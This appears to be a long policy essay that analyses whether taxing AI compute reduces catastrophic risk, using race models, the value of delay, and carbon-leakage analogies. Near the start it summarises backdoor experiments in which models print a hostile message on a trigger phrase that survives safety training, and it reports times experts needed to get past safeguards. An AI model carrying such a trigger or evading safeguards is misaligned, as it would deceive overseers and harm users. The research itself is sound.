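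There are good reasons to doubt that these results extend to the most powerful systems. The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose with model size. In fitted curves, they were about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky dispositions in the 72-billion-parameter model, with wide margins of error. Larger models also initially gave fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured the work needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57.

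The hidden behaviour is the closest of the five to what people fear from a deceptive AI. Canale trained models to print a hostile message whenever they saw a certain phrase. Safety training that included the phrase removed the behaviour within 256 examples at every model size. Without the phrase, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. More compute for the same kind of training mostly didn't help there, because the limiting factor was knowing what to look for.

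The exponents also differ so much that their average would be misleading. Canale shows that when a developer must keep several risks under control, the one with the highest exponent eventually takes most of the effort. Suppose two risks, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2, each need one unit of safety compute today. After capability compute grows a hundredfold, the first needs 10 units and the second about 250. One serious risk with an exponent above the threshold could therefore outweigh many ordinary failures with exponents below it.

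Even at a fixed failure rate, the odds of disaster can rise as models become more capable. A model that ignores its instructions once in ten thousand tasks is more dangerous if it can break into other computers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet judged its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable and worked with more autonomy. A developer may have to lower failure rates as capability rises to keep the odds of disaster constant, so exponents based on fixed failure rates probably understate the exponent that matters for Claim 1.

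Comparisons between released models are less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. For two leading systems released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the other's. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safeguards, the extra spending could offset the extra difficulty, and the relationship could look flat even if θ is positive.

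Some kinds of safety improve with capability. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents in an online shop designed to steer them towards worse purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. Two smaller models from the same generation did so 0% and 12% of the time with little reasoning. But in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's real circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on avoiding harm.

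The kind of failure may change as well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned and acted. Larger models were less consistent in several experiments, but the effect of size varied. An erratic system may need different safeguards from one that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and a single exponent can't represent that difference.

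Most estimates for failures that researchers can already measure and correct fall below the threshold. If these estimates also held for catastrophic risk, a uniform compute tax would make the race slightly more dangerous in this model. Someone who supports the tax on safety grounds has to believe that the dangers of future systems grow faster than the ability to control them. Many people worried about AI hold this view, and the rising exponents give it some support, but it is still a forecast.

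### Giving one developer a lower price

Governments and cloud companies can also make compute cheaper for some developers than for others, and export limits have a similar effect. In a race, changing the price for one developer also changes what its rival does.

In the worked case with θ = 2, suppose both developers pay 1 for compute and the price then halves for one of them. The favoured developer now has a 57% chance of winning, but the chance of no disaster falls from 0.876 to 0.867. The favoured developer buys more compute for both safety and capability, and the added risk from its stronger system outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work. Its rival, which still pays 1, keeps capability compute almost unchanged but cuts safety compute by about 11%, because it is now less likely to win the prize and so gains less from preventing a disaster.

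A much larger discount can have the opposite effect. According to Claim 2, if developers lose something in a disaster (d > 0), a low enough compute price for one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The rival becomes practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

This assumes the prize is the same size however powerful the winning system is. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim isn't strictly true if developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. They don't mention another exception, which arises when θ is 0 and either developer can cause a disaster. The rival's safety then depends only on the safety compute it buys, and it still pays full price for that compute. With d = 1 and the other numbers from the worked case, a rival with no hope of winning would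 stop buying safety compute once it had about a 75% chance of not causing a disaster, however safe the favoured developer was.

Claim 3 covers developers who differ in skill. Suppose the leader gets twice as much performance as its competitor from the same compute, and a government can halve the price of compute for either one. If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Helping the leader widens the gap and pushes the weaker developer to invest less in safety, so it is better to help the weaker developer when either one can cause a disaster. If θ is moderately high, developers are reluctant to invest in safety, and helping the leader relieves some of the pressure on it. If θ is higher still, helping neither is safest. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping its competitor whenever θ is above −1.

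*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that lagging developers take risks. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the risks fell on the participant who took them, whereas a real AI disaster would harm others too.

Claim 4 concerns when it is better to give the discount to the more careful developer. Here the careful developer believes safety is expensive (a low A), while its rival believes safety is cheap and so buys less of it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better when the two disagree strongly enough, but subsidising its rival can be better when they disagree less. If either developer can cause a disaster, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful one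 is better.

A modest discount for the careful developer can backfire because the two developers react differently to falling behind. The careless one cuts safety when it is put at a disadvantage, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that with extra safety work. If the careless developer gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure to race, and the careful one doesn't sacrifice much safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern under many settings when they define the careful developer as the one that expects a disaster to do more harm (a higher d).

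That result should worry anyone who wants to steer chips to the "responsible" company. The result doesn't apply to a developer that cares about safety for its own sake, because developers in the model value safety only as a way to keep the prize and avoid the loss. But a government can't easily tell such a developer from one that merely thinks safety is difficult. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper for general readers, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't "an especially promising way to improve safety". Jensen thinks a price that depends on behaviour, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

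### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a computer, at a finite set of values, and say that these aren't strict mathematical results. Claim 1 looks solid, since the equations for identical developers lead to the same condition. The claims about unequal prices are less secure, as the exception to Claim 2 shows, and are best read as examples of what can happen in a race.

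The model also leaves out researchers' labour. If safety work relies more on people than capability work does, a rise in the price of compute would raise its cost less, which could offset some of the harm when θ is low. Adding labour would mean combining a single developer's cost shares with the incentives of a race. Jensen and colleagues encourage others to add more inputs but don't do so themselves.

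The race in this model also happens all at once. Developers make a single choice, one of them wins, and a disaster either happens or doesn't. A tax therefore can't delay the dangerous system and give people more time to learn how to control it. If someone favours a tax because it would provide that time, a bad result under Claim 1 counts against only part of their case. Models that track risk from month to month can include the value of delay.

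The model also assumes that somebody always wins the prize, even if expensive compute leaves both developers with weak systems. In reality, a high enough tax might keep anyone from building a dangerous system for years. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave the race either, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it is likely to perform poorly where some would rather not compete.

### More competitors

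Adding a third identical developer to the worked case, with θ = 0 and the price at 1, lowers the chance of no disaster from 0.43 to 0.13. Each developer still spends about two fifths of its compute on safety. But one more company could now cause a disaster, and each buys less than a third as much compute because it is less likely to win and the prize is less likely to survive. If the price then doubles, there is no equal level of spending above zero that all three would stick to. The model doesn't allow developers to exit, so it stops being useful in cases like this.

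*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. In the three-developer example, by contrast, the split between safety and capability barely changed.

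Cutting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, and cuts raise the risk because they leave each firm with less to put into safety. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, and cuts lower the risk. Firms race even then because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026).

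If a compute tax works by shrinking each firm's budget, it would delay AGI whether there are few firms or many, but it would make AGI less safe on arrival with few firms and safer with many. In Claim 1, the sign depends on θ instead. The number of firms and θ could both matter, since Jensen and colleagues let developers buy as much compute as they want at a given price, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a limited amount to divide. A developer with easy access to investors' money is closer to the Jensen model, and one with a fixed chip allocation is closer to the Bueno de Mesquita model.

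A government can't work out which side of the critical number it is on just by counting firms. It would also have to know whether the firms expect to gain from AGI after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and it can't infer this from their behaviour because they race in either case.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the extra labs don't change the industry's total danger at a given level of research effort. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. A tax on all developers therefore has an advantage over a voluntary pledge, but it loses part of that advantage if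 it misses some of them.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capabilities. A compute tax might reduce the number of competitors if some couldn't afford it, but it would leave the rest with less compute instead of supporting them. It would also remove developers according to their finances, so the one that dropped out could be the most careful.

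## Valuing the time that slower progress buys

Even if every developer keeps the same balance between safety and capability research, a compute tax could make AI safer by giving people a few more months to learn how to control dangerous systems before anyone builds them. But models already in use can do harm while everyone waits for better safeguards. The delay makes AI safer only if what people learn removes more danger than the delay adds.

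### A model in which safety takes time

Gan's race model, from November 2026, follows development month by month through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a developer's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

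Capability runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and it rises at the rate

pace of capability = φ × (research share × total compute)^0.5

where φ is how productive research is with the developer's best current model. It grows tenfold over the period, because better models help to build their successors. The exponent of 0.5 means that doubling the pace takes four times the research compute. At full speed the whole takeoff lasts 18 months, and progress accelerates so much that the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half takes 3.

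Safety knowledge, S, builds up with the calendar:

growth of S per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

Half of the learning at the normal 5% share needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from watching how released models behave. Knowledge never goes out of date in this version of the model, so what researchers learn early also protects against later, stronger systems.

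The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

hazard = (h + k × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard from a month of using a model of a given capability, and k is the hazard from each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the hazard from use but not from the steps themselves. A year of safety research at the normal rate raises S by about 1.03, which cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. The total hazard over the takeoff is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

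Nearly all of these numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which says it is highly uncertain and gives figures "for the sake of example". The example also supposes that strict safety rules could lower the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and derives the learning rate of 0.086 from it. Gan also assumes that half the danger comes from models in use, that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale, and that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The results follow from these inputs and aren't forecasts.

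The 5% for safety does have a little support. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's figure that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026.

### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in H from one more month of delay. At full speed it is 8.3%, so H falls by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to about 73%. Arriving later lowers H by about 0.108 because safety knowledge has more time to build up, but spending longer with dangerous models in use raises it by about 0.026 (the difference isn't exactly 0.083 because of rounding).

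If nobody learns anything from safety research, slower progress only adds exposure. A month of delay then has negative value at every research share in Gan's calibration, so there is no safety reason to slow down.

Even steady safety learning doesn't guarantee that delay helps. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a month, comes entirely from models in use and doesn't rise with capability. With Gan's rate of learning, the chance of catastrophe is 8.7% over an 18-month takeoff and 9.4% over a 22-month one. The risk falls every month, but there is no greater danger ahead that the new knowledge could reduce, so a longer takeoff only adds time at risk. The case for delay therefore depends on the worst dangers still being ahead.

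The value of an extra month also depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the takeoff at full speed lasts 9 months instead of 18, the same total danger falls within half the time, so each month of exposure is more dangerous. The loss from exposure rises to 6.4% while the gain from learning stays at about 11%, so the value of a month falls by nearly half.

A person's estimate of the overall risk matters even more. Gan recalculates the value of a month for lower chances of catastrophe, and the last column of the table below converts that value into percentage points.

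| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month | Fall in that chance from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 2.1 points |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 0.31% | 0.3 points |

Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't cover a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous than AI development in general.

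### Halving everyone's compute

Gan doesn't model a tax, but the equations can accommodate one. Suppose a tax halves every developer's compute from the start of the takeoff and keeps it at half of what it would have been. With a demand elasticity of 1, that would take a doubling of the price. If developers keep the same shares, the arrival time T satisfies

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(old research compute ÷ new research compute) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

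The equation uses 12 because research capacity doubles every twelve months when compute doubles every six. Halving the compute makes the right-hand side 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, so T is 22.1 months and the takeoff lasts 4.1 months longer.

A developer that loses half its compute falls six months behind in hardware but less in capability, because it keeps the models it had when the tax began. A 20% cut delays arrival by only 1.3 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. A 0.9% price rise, roughly what Virginia's electricity tax adds, delays arrival by a day and a half.

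All of this assumes that developers keep dividing their compute in the same proportions, but in Gan's race they wouldn't. Each developer weighs an earlier arrival and a better chance of commercial leadership against its part of the added risk. A tax on everybody changes none of these, so each developer still wants as much research compute as before, which was half of the old total and is all of the new one. Since Gan holds safety at 5%, developers can raise research to at most 95%, and only if they stop serving customers. Research then gets 47.5 units of compute instead of 50. Halving the world's AI compute therefore lengthens the takeoff by nine days, to 18.3 months.

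If the tax removes less than about 47% of compute, developers in this race can restore their research completely, so there is no delay. With a 20% cut, for example, research goes from 50% of the original total to 62.5% of the smaller one, and customers lose 42% of their compute.

This result is extreme because the developers in Gan's race care about the prize at the end and give no weight to revenue from customers along the way. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon struggle to pay for its chips, so it would probably protect some of its sales and accept a delay of between nine days and four months. But it could move chips away from serving customers if it chose to. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

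Some developers also have less customer compute to divert to research than those in Gan's race. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% had all gone to capability research, halving its compute would delay arrival by about 2.5 months, even if it raised research's share of the remaining compute to the 95% limit. The actual delay would be shorter, because the 73% also covers safety work, free users and the company's own use of its models.

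In Gan's model, safety learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, so a tax that halves safety compute doesn't slow learning. The effect on risk depends on this assumption, which matters less in Gan's own comparisons. It is hard to believe if safety researchers need chips for their experiments. In the last column below, halving safety compute instead slows learning as much as halving safety's share would, by about 15%.

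| Response to losing half of all compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe, same rate of learning | Chance of catastrophe, slower learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, for comparison | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| Keep the same shares | 22.1 months | 66% | 75% |
| Raise research to 95% | 18.3 months | 74% | 81% |

With slower learning, four extra months bring almost no benefit, because researchers learn about as much in 22 months as they would have learned in 18 or 19. Even the last column assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If all of it needed dedicated compute, with the same square-root returns, halving compute at constant shares would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 83%. With these inputs, the scale effect makes development safer only if more than about half of safety learning comes from the passage of time rather than from compute.

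Extra time clearly does allow some preparation. After a security breach made OpenAI pause its own training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI companies might have to pace development to give "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hospitals that replace vulnerable software and legislators who write new rules need time more than they need an AI developer's chips. Research on whether a powerful model is deceiving its makers seems more likely to need both time and chips.

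### Whether rivals race or hold back

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms respond to each other continuously, which makes mutual restraint possible. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A "safety threshold", which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, moves forward at a steady speed g that the firms don't control. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes beyond it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and pausing doesn't remove that danger until the threshold catches up.

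A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Suppose the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ and both firms start at the threshold.

| Hazard beyond the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and lasting restraint isn't stable |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing and restraint are both stable |
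| λ above (1 − g)α | The firms can keep to the threshold, and constant racing isn't stable |

A firm that races gains 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time than one that keeps to the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), so both would earn more by holding back when the hazard is higher than that. But a firm whose rival races anyway would give up (1 − g)α by holding back alone. When the hazard is between these two values, each firm does what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 could lead both firms to race or both to hold back.

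Fudenberg and Koh don't include a tax, but their constant-hazard case is easy to extend to cover one. If a tax lowers the firms' top speed from 1 to c, then 1 − g becomes c − g in both cutoffs.

| Effect of the tax | Top speed | Safety speed | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Outcome when λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Either |
| Slows only the firms | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Restraint |
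| Slows both by 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Restraint |
| Slows safety much more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Either |

A tax could therefore end a race by reducing what each firm gains from running ahead, even if it slows safety research by the same proportion. Gan's model of the race can't show this benefit. The tax would have to be large, though. If the pace of research depends on the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a 20% lower top speed requires 36% less research compute. The top speed doesn't fall at all if firms can make up the loss by moving chips from serving customers to research.

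Restraint is also easier to arrange early. If capability is already far past the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long and is so dangerous that the leading firm prefers to keep racing. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because when firms see each other's models only after release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators track progress inside companies. The records for a flat compute tax wouldn't be a good substitute, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to research without using more chips in total.

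### Early months and late months

Delay may be worth far more at some stages of development than at others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay by felipecalerof, describes a "critical window" of capability in which preparation is most productive. Systems in this window are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to study the problem directly, and capable enough to help with the work, but not yet very dangerous themselves. A slowdown helps if it lengthens the time spent in the window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays everything by six months.

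A pause may even shorten the window. While it stops developers from training larger models, chipmakers keep improving their chips and researchers keep finding better methods. This unused progress, called an "overhang", accumulates until the pause ends. Developers can then train much more powerful models for the same money, so capability rises faster than it would have without the pause. If they are still catching up when they reach the window, they will pass through it more quickly. The problem is worse after a long or severe pause, and it fades if the window comes long enough after the pause ends.

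A compute tax should cause less of a jump than a pause, provided it stays in place. Developers can keep growing, and as AI becomes more valuable they will be willing to pay more tax. This uses up some of the stored progress, but it also means the tax slows them less. A tax that lasts for years might slow hardware progress as well, because chipmakers improve partly by producing in volume. In a chip shortage, there may be little spare hardware to accumulate. felipecalerof admits that it is hard to be confident about any of this, since it depends on how chip supply and investment would respond.

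A bigger weakness of a flat tax is that most of the delay comes early. In the calculation with halved compute and constant shares, 3.7 of the 4.1 extra months fall in the first half of the capability scale. The second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger at full speed, grows from 2.9 months to about 3.3. AI Futures Project likewise objects to fixed limits on research compute because they add time mostly at low levels of capability, when the available AI systems are less useful for safety research.

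Making the later stages last longer would require a tax that keeps rising. If the elasticity of demand is 1, slowing the growth of new computing power from its recent 2.5-fold a year to twofold would require the tax to raise the price of compute by 25% in the first year and by another 25% every year after that. After three years, compute would cost nearly twice as much as it would without the tax. felipecalerof prefers limits on research compute that officials can adjust as they learn more, partly because such a tax schedule is hard to choose in advance.

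However, Gan's equations suggest that early months are worth more than late ones. The next table shows the effect they predict for a one-month pause, during which safety research continues but compute stops growing.

| Start of the pause | Fall in H from more learning | Rise in H from longer exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the takeoff | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 8.6% | 5.1% |
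| Four fifths of the way up (month 17) | 4.6% | 22.3% |

An early pause works well here because the models in use are fairly harmless and everything learned during the pause protects against all the danger ahead. By month 17, most of the danger has passed and the current models are very dangerous, so pausing for a month then does far more harm than good. Taking those models out of use would help, but a pause in development doesn't do that. A tax might do it to some extent, since fewer copies run when compute is more expensive. The calculation leaves out this effect because Gan's hazard depends only on how capable the models are, not on how many copies are running.

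The disagreement is over whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan's main version assumes that it doesn't, while felipecalerof and the AI Futures Project assume that it does. If safety research in month 17 were about five times as productive as Gan assumes, the late pause would break even. That is plausible, because AI assistance in the model makes capability research about six times as productive by then as at the start.

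Early delay can be worthwhile even if safety research at the beginning of the takeoff is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. A month's pause would then lower H by about 1.2% through learning and raise it by 0.2% through exposure. The early pause becomes nearly worthless only if the knowledge doesn't carry over, for instance because methods that control weak models fail on strong ones. There is little evidence on whether this happens, but the possibility is a better reason to doubt a flat tax than the fact that the tax acts early.

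### What waiting costs

A month's delay also postpones the benefits of better AI. In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan counts two losses for customers when capability research slows down. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that research no longer needs after the takeoff. If customers can use all of those chips, their share of compute then rises from 45% to 95%, which Gan's square-root valuation treats as 45% more service. A compute tax adds a third loss because customers have less compute in the meantime. These losses don't include the harm from delaying specific benefits, such as a cure that arrives a year late.

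Another paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives an idea of how much safety developers could gain for the same sacrifice if they kept their compute and used it differently. Gan considers a developer that first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path, with a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the plan with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. Under a more drastic plan, meant to work even if safety research is much less productive, they lose 13%, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. A tax that only removes compute imposes some of the same losses on customers without giving safety researchers any more compute.

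How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on how much weight these losses get. If the three developers in Gan's race could agree on a common speed, they would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. But the only loss from waiting that they count is a 3% annual discount on their own future profits. Someone with an illness that better AI might cure would count a much larger loss. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 5% would give up a month of AI's benefits for a reduction of 0.3 percentage points in that risk.

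Standing still can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the next model. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can lower total risk when the present state of the world isn't safe. This would be true if, for example, better AI were the quickest route to defences against engineered diseases. felipecalerof warns that a longer stay at any level of capability also gives thieves more time to steal a model and other developers more time to copy it. Time in the critical window can therefore do net harm if nobody uses it to prepare.

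A compute tax doesn't oblige a developer, a regulator or a hospital to use the months it provides. As Gan puts it, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard". People may also put off preparing until the danger looks close, in which case delaying the danger would only delay their preparations.

The most common political objection is that rivals abroad would use the time instead. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up may take longer than the current lead partly because Chinese developers would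 have less to copy, since the group expects slower American progress at the frontier to slow China too. If a tax delayed American developers by 4.1 months and left Chinese ones free to continue, it could use up at least a third of that year.

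## Counting the activity that moves elsewhere

When one country taxes compute, some of the work moves to places the tax doesn't reach. Climate economists have long studied the same problem under the name "carbon leakage", which they measure as the share of a country's emissions cut that is offset by increases elsewhere.

### How carbon leaks

Suppose Europe taxes the carbon from its steelworks and other countries don't. European steel becomes more expensive, so some customers buy from foreign mills, and over the years steel companies build more of their new plants abroad. Europe also burns less coal, which lowers the world price of coal and leads other countries to burn more.

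*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold a permit for each tonne they emit, which puts a price on carbon much as a tax does. It also describes "internal leakage", in which activity moves between firms or industries in the same country because the scheme covers only some of them.

Most estimates of leakage come from models. Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, studied how American manufacturing and trade responded to past changes in energy prices, then used the results to simulate a national carbon tax. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper, is instead based on what happened at cement and steel plants as carbon prices rose.

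| Activity | Leakage rate | Evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading, 25 studies | −8% to 90%, mean 27% | Models | Chen and colleagues |
| US manufacturing | 46% (median) | Simulation from past responses | Fowlie and Reguant |
| European cement | 20% to 73% | Models | Fowlie and Reguant |
| Electricity, California's scheme | 45% | Model | Chen and colleagues |
| Cement and steel, through trade only | About 13% | Rough calculation from plant data | *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* |

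Studies of existing carbon prices find less leakage through trade than most models predict. Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies and found no statistically significant effect on trade in goods, but they did find that companies steered new investment away from places with a carbon price. The trade result may understate leakage, because most of those studies cover the early years of Europe's emissions trading scheme, when regulators gave vulnerable industries free permits.

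A low carbon price doesn't guarantee a low leakage rate. China's pilot schemes pushed investment elsewhere even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average. A small compute tax would move little compute in total, but the share of the domestic reduction that reappeared abroad could be as high as it would be under a large tax.

Wider coverage reduces leakage much more. In the models, the leakage rate falls by nearly 5 percentage points for each extra 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. One study in the review estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined Europe's efforts.

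### Why leakage can be negative

A carbon tax can also reduce emissions in places it doesn't cover. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, show how this could happen with a model of two industries that share a fixed stock of capital. When only one of them faces a higher carbon tax, some customers switch to the other, which makes the untaxed industry grow. But the taxed industry also needs capital for cleaner equipment. It draws that capital away from the untaxed industry, which makes the untaxed industry shrink. The net effect is

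change in untaxed emissions = a × c × (σc − σf) × rise in the tax

where a is the taxed industry's share of all capital and c is carbon's share of its costs. The term σc measures how readily customers switch between the two products, and σf how readily taxed firms replace carbon with capital. Leakage is negative when firms can adapt more easily than customers can switch. If a, c and σc are all one half, a 10% rise in the tax increases untaxed emissions by about 1% when firms can't adapt at all. It reduces them by about 4% when σf is 2.

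Something similar could happen in AI if taxed developers made up for lost chips by hiring researchers away from untaxed ones. But this would help less than it does with pollution, because a developer that replaces chips with good researchers may still build the same dangerous system.

Technology can also make leakage negative. Gerlagh and Kuik (2014), in *Spill or leak?*, modelled a climate policy that leads firms to invent ways of saving energy. Foreign firms that copy the inventions burn less fuel, and a moderate amount of copying is enough to make leakage negative. With compute, copying increases risk instead, because a tax encourages methods that get more out of each chip, and a foreign developer that copies them can build a more powerful system with the chips it already has. But if the tax slows the leading developers, their rivals have fewer advances to copy.

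### Charging at the border

A border adjustment charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, at the same rate domestic producers pay. It may also refund the tax on exports. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border adjustments lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would still leave most of the 27% average. Some leakage remains partly because a charge on imported steel doesn't stop other countries from burning the coal that Europe no longer buys.

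There is little evidence so far on how the European Union's border charge affects leakage. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They owe money on goods imported since January 2026, but they aren't scheduled to start buying the certificates that cover the charge until February 2027. The case for border adjustments therefore still depends mainly on models.

A country could try the same approach with AI by charging foreign companies for the compute behind the services they sell there. Officials can fairly easily tell which customer used the chips that answered a question. Training compute is harder to assign because one training run serves customers everywhere. If a foreign developer makes 40% of its sales in the taxing country, officials might charge it for 40% of its training compute. A 25% tax would add only 10% to its training costs, compared with 25% for a developer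 that trains in the taxing country. A foreign developer with no customers in the taxing country would pay nothing, even if its research were dangerous.

### How compute leaks

A developer can avoid a national tax by putting its next data centre abroad. It keeps the same staff and safety rules, and it can usually keep the same customers because answers travel over the internet at almost no cost. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a working paper on American ozone rules, finds that companies with plants in several areas fully offset the cuts at their regulated plants by shifting activity elsewhere. Chen and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no significant shift of emissions by multinational companies from the EU to their sites elsewhere.

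The big cloud companies have data centres in many places, so they can shift work between them. Moving work from Virginia to another state would cost Virginia revenue, but it wouldn't affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, since the same company would be doing the same work.

Customers can also switch to a developer that doesn't pay the tax, which gives that developer more revenue to spend on research. High transport costs partly protect cement makers from distant competitors, but AI companies have almost no such protection. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, found that carbon taxes and trading schemes increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit of imports. If AI customers behaved the same way, business would go disproportionately to developers with weak safeguards.

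Finally, the chips that taxed buyers give up become available to everyone else. Each of those chips either goes to another buyer or never gets made, so in a competitive market

leakage through chip sales = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + e)

where f is the untaxed buyers' share of world purchases, d is their elasticity of demand (without the minus sign) and e is the elasticity of chip supply. Suppose untaxed buyers account for half the market and d is 1. If chipmakers adjust output easily, with e at 2, leakage is 20%. If e is 0.5, it is 50%. If factories sell everything they can make whatever the price, e is zero and leakage is 100%.

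In a severe shortage like that of 2026, a national tax could therefore push many chips abroad without reducing the number in use. A worldwide tax would leave them nowhere to go, but it would come mostly out of chipmakers' profits, so it wouldn't reduce the number either. Coal has shown a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that when American power stations switched from coal to gas, coal exports rose, which could have pushed total leakage above 100%. Export limits might stop chips from moving abroad, but they have their own problems.

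### The break-even rule

A tax can reduce the world's total compute and still raise total risk if some compute moves to more dangerous developers. Fowlie and Reguant show that carbon leakage depends on how much foreign production rises and how much foreign producers emit per unit. Similarly, the risk from compute that moves elsewhere depends on how much moves and how much risk the developers who receive it create per unit.

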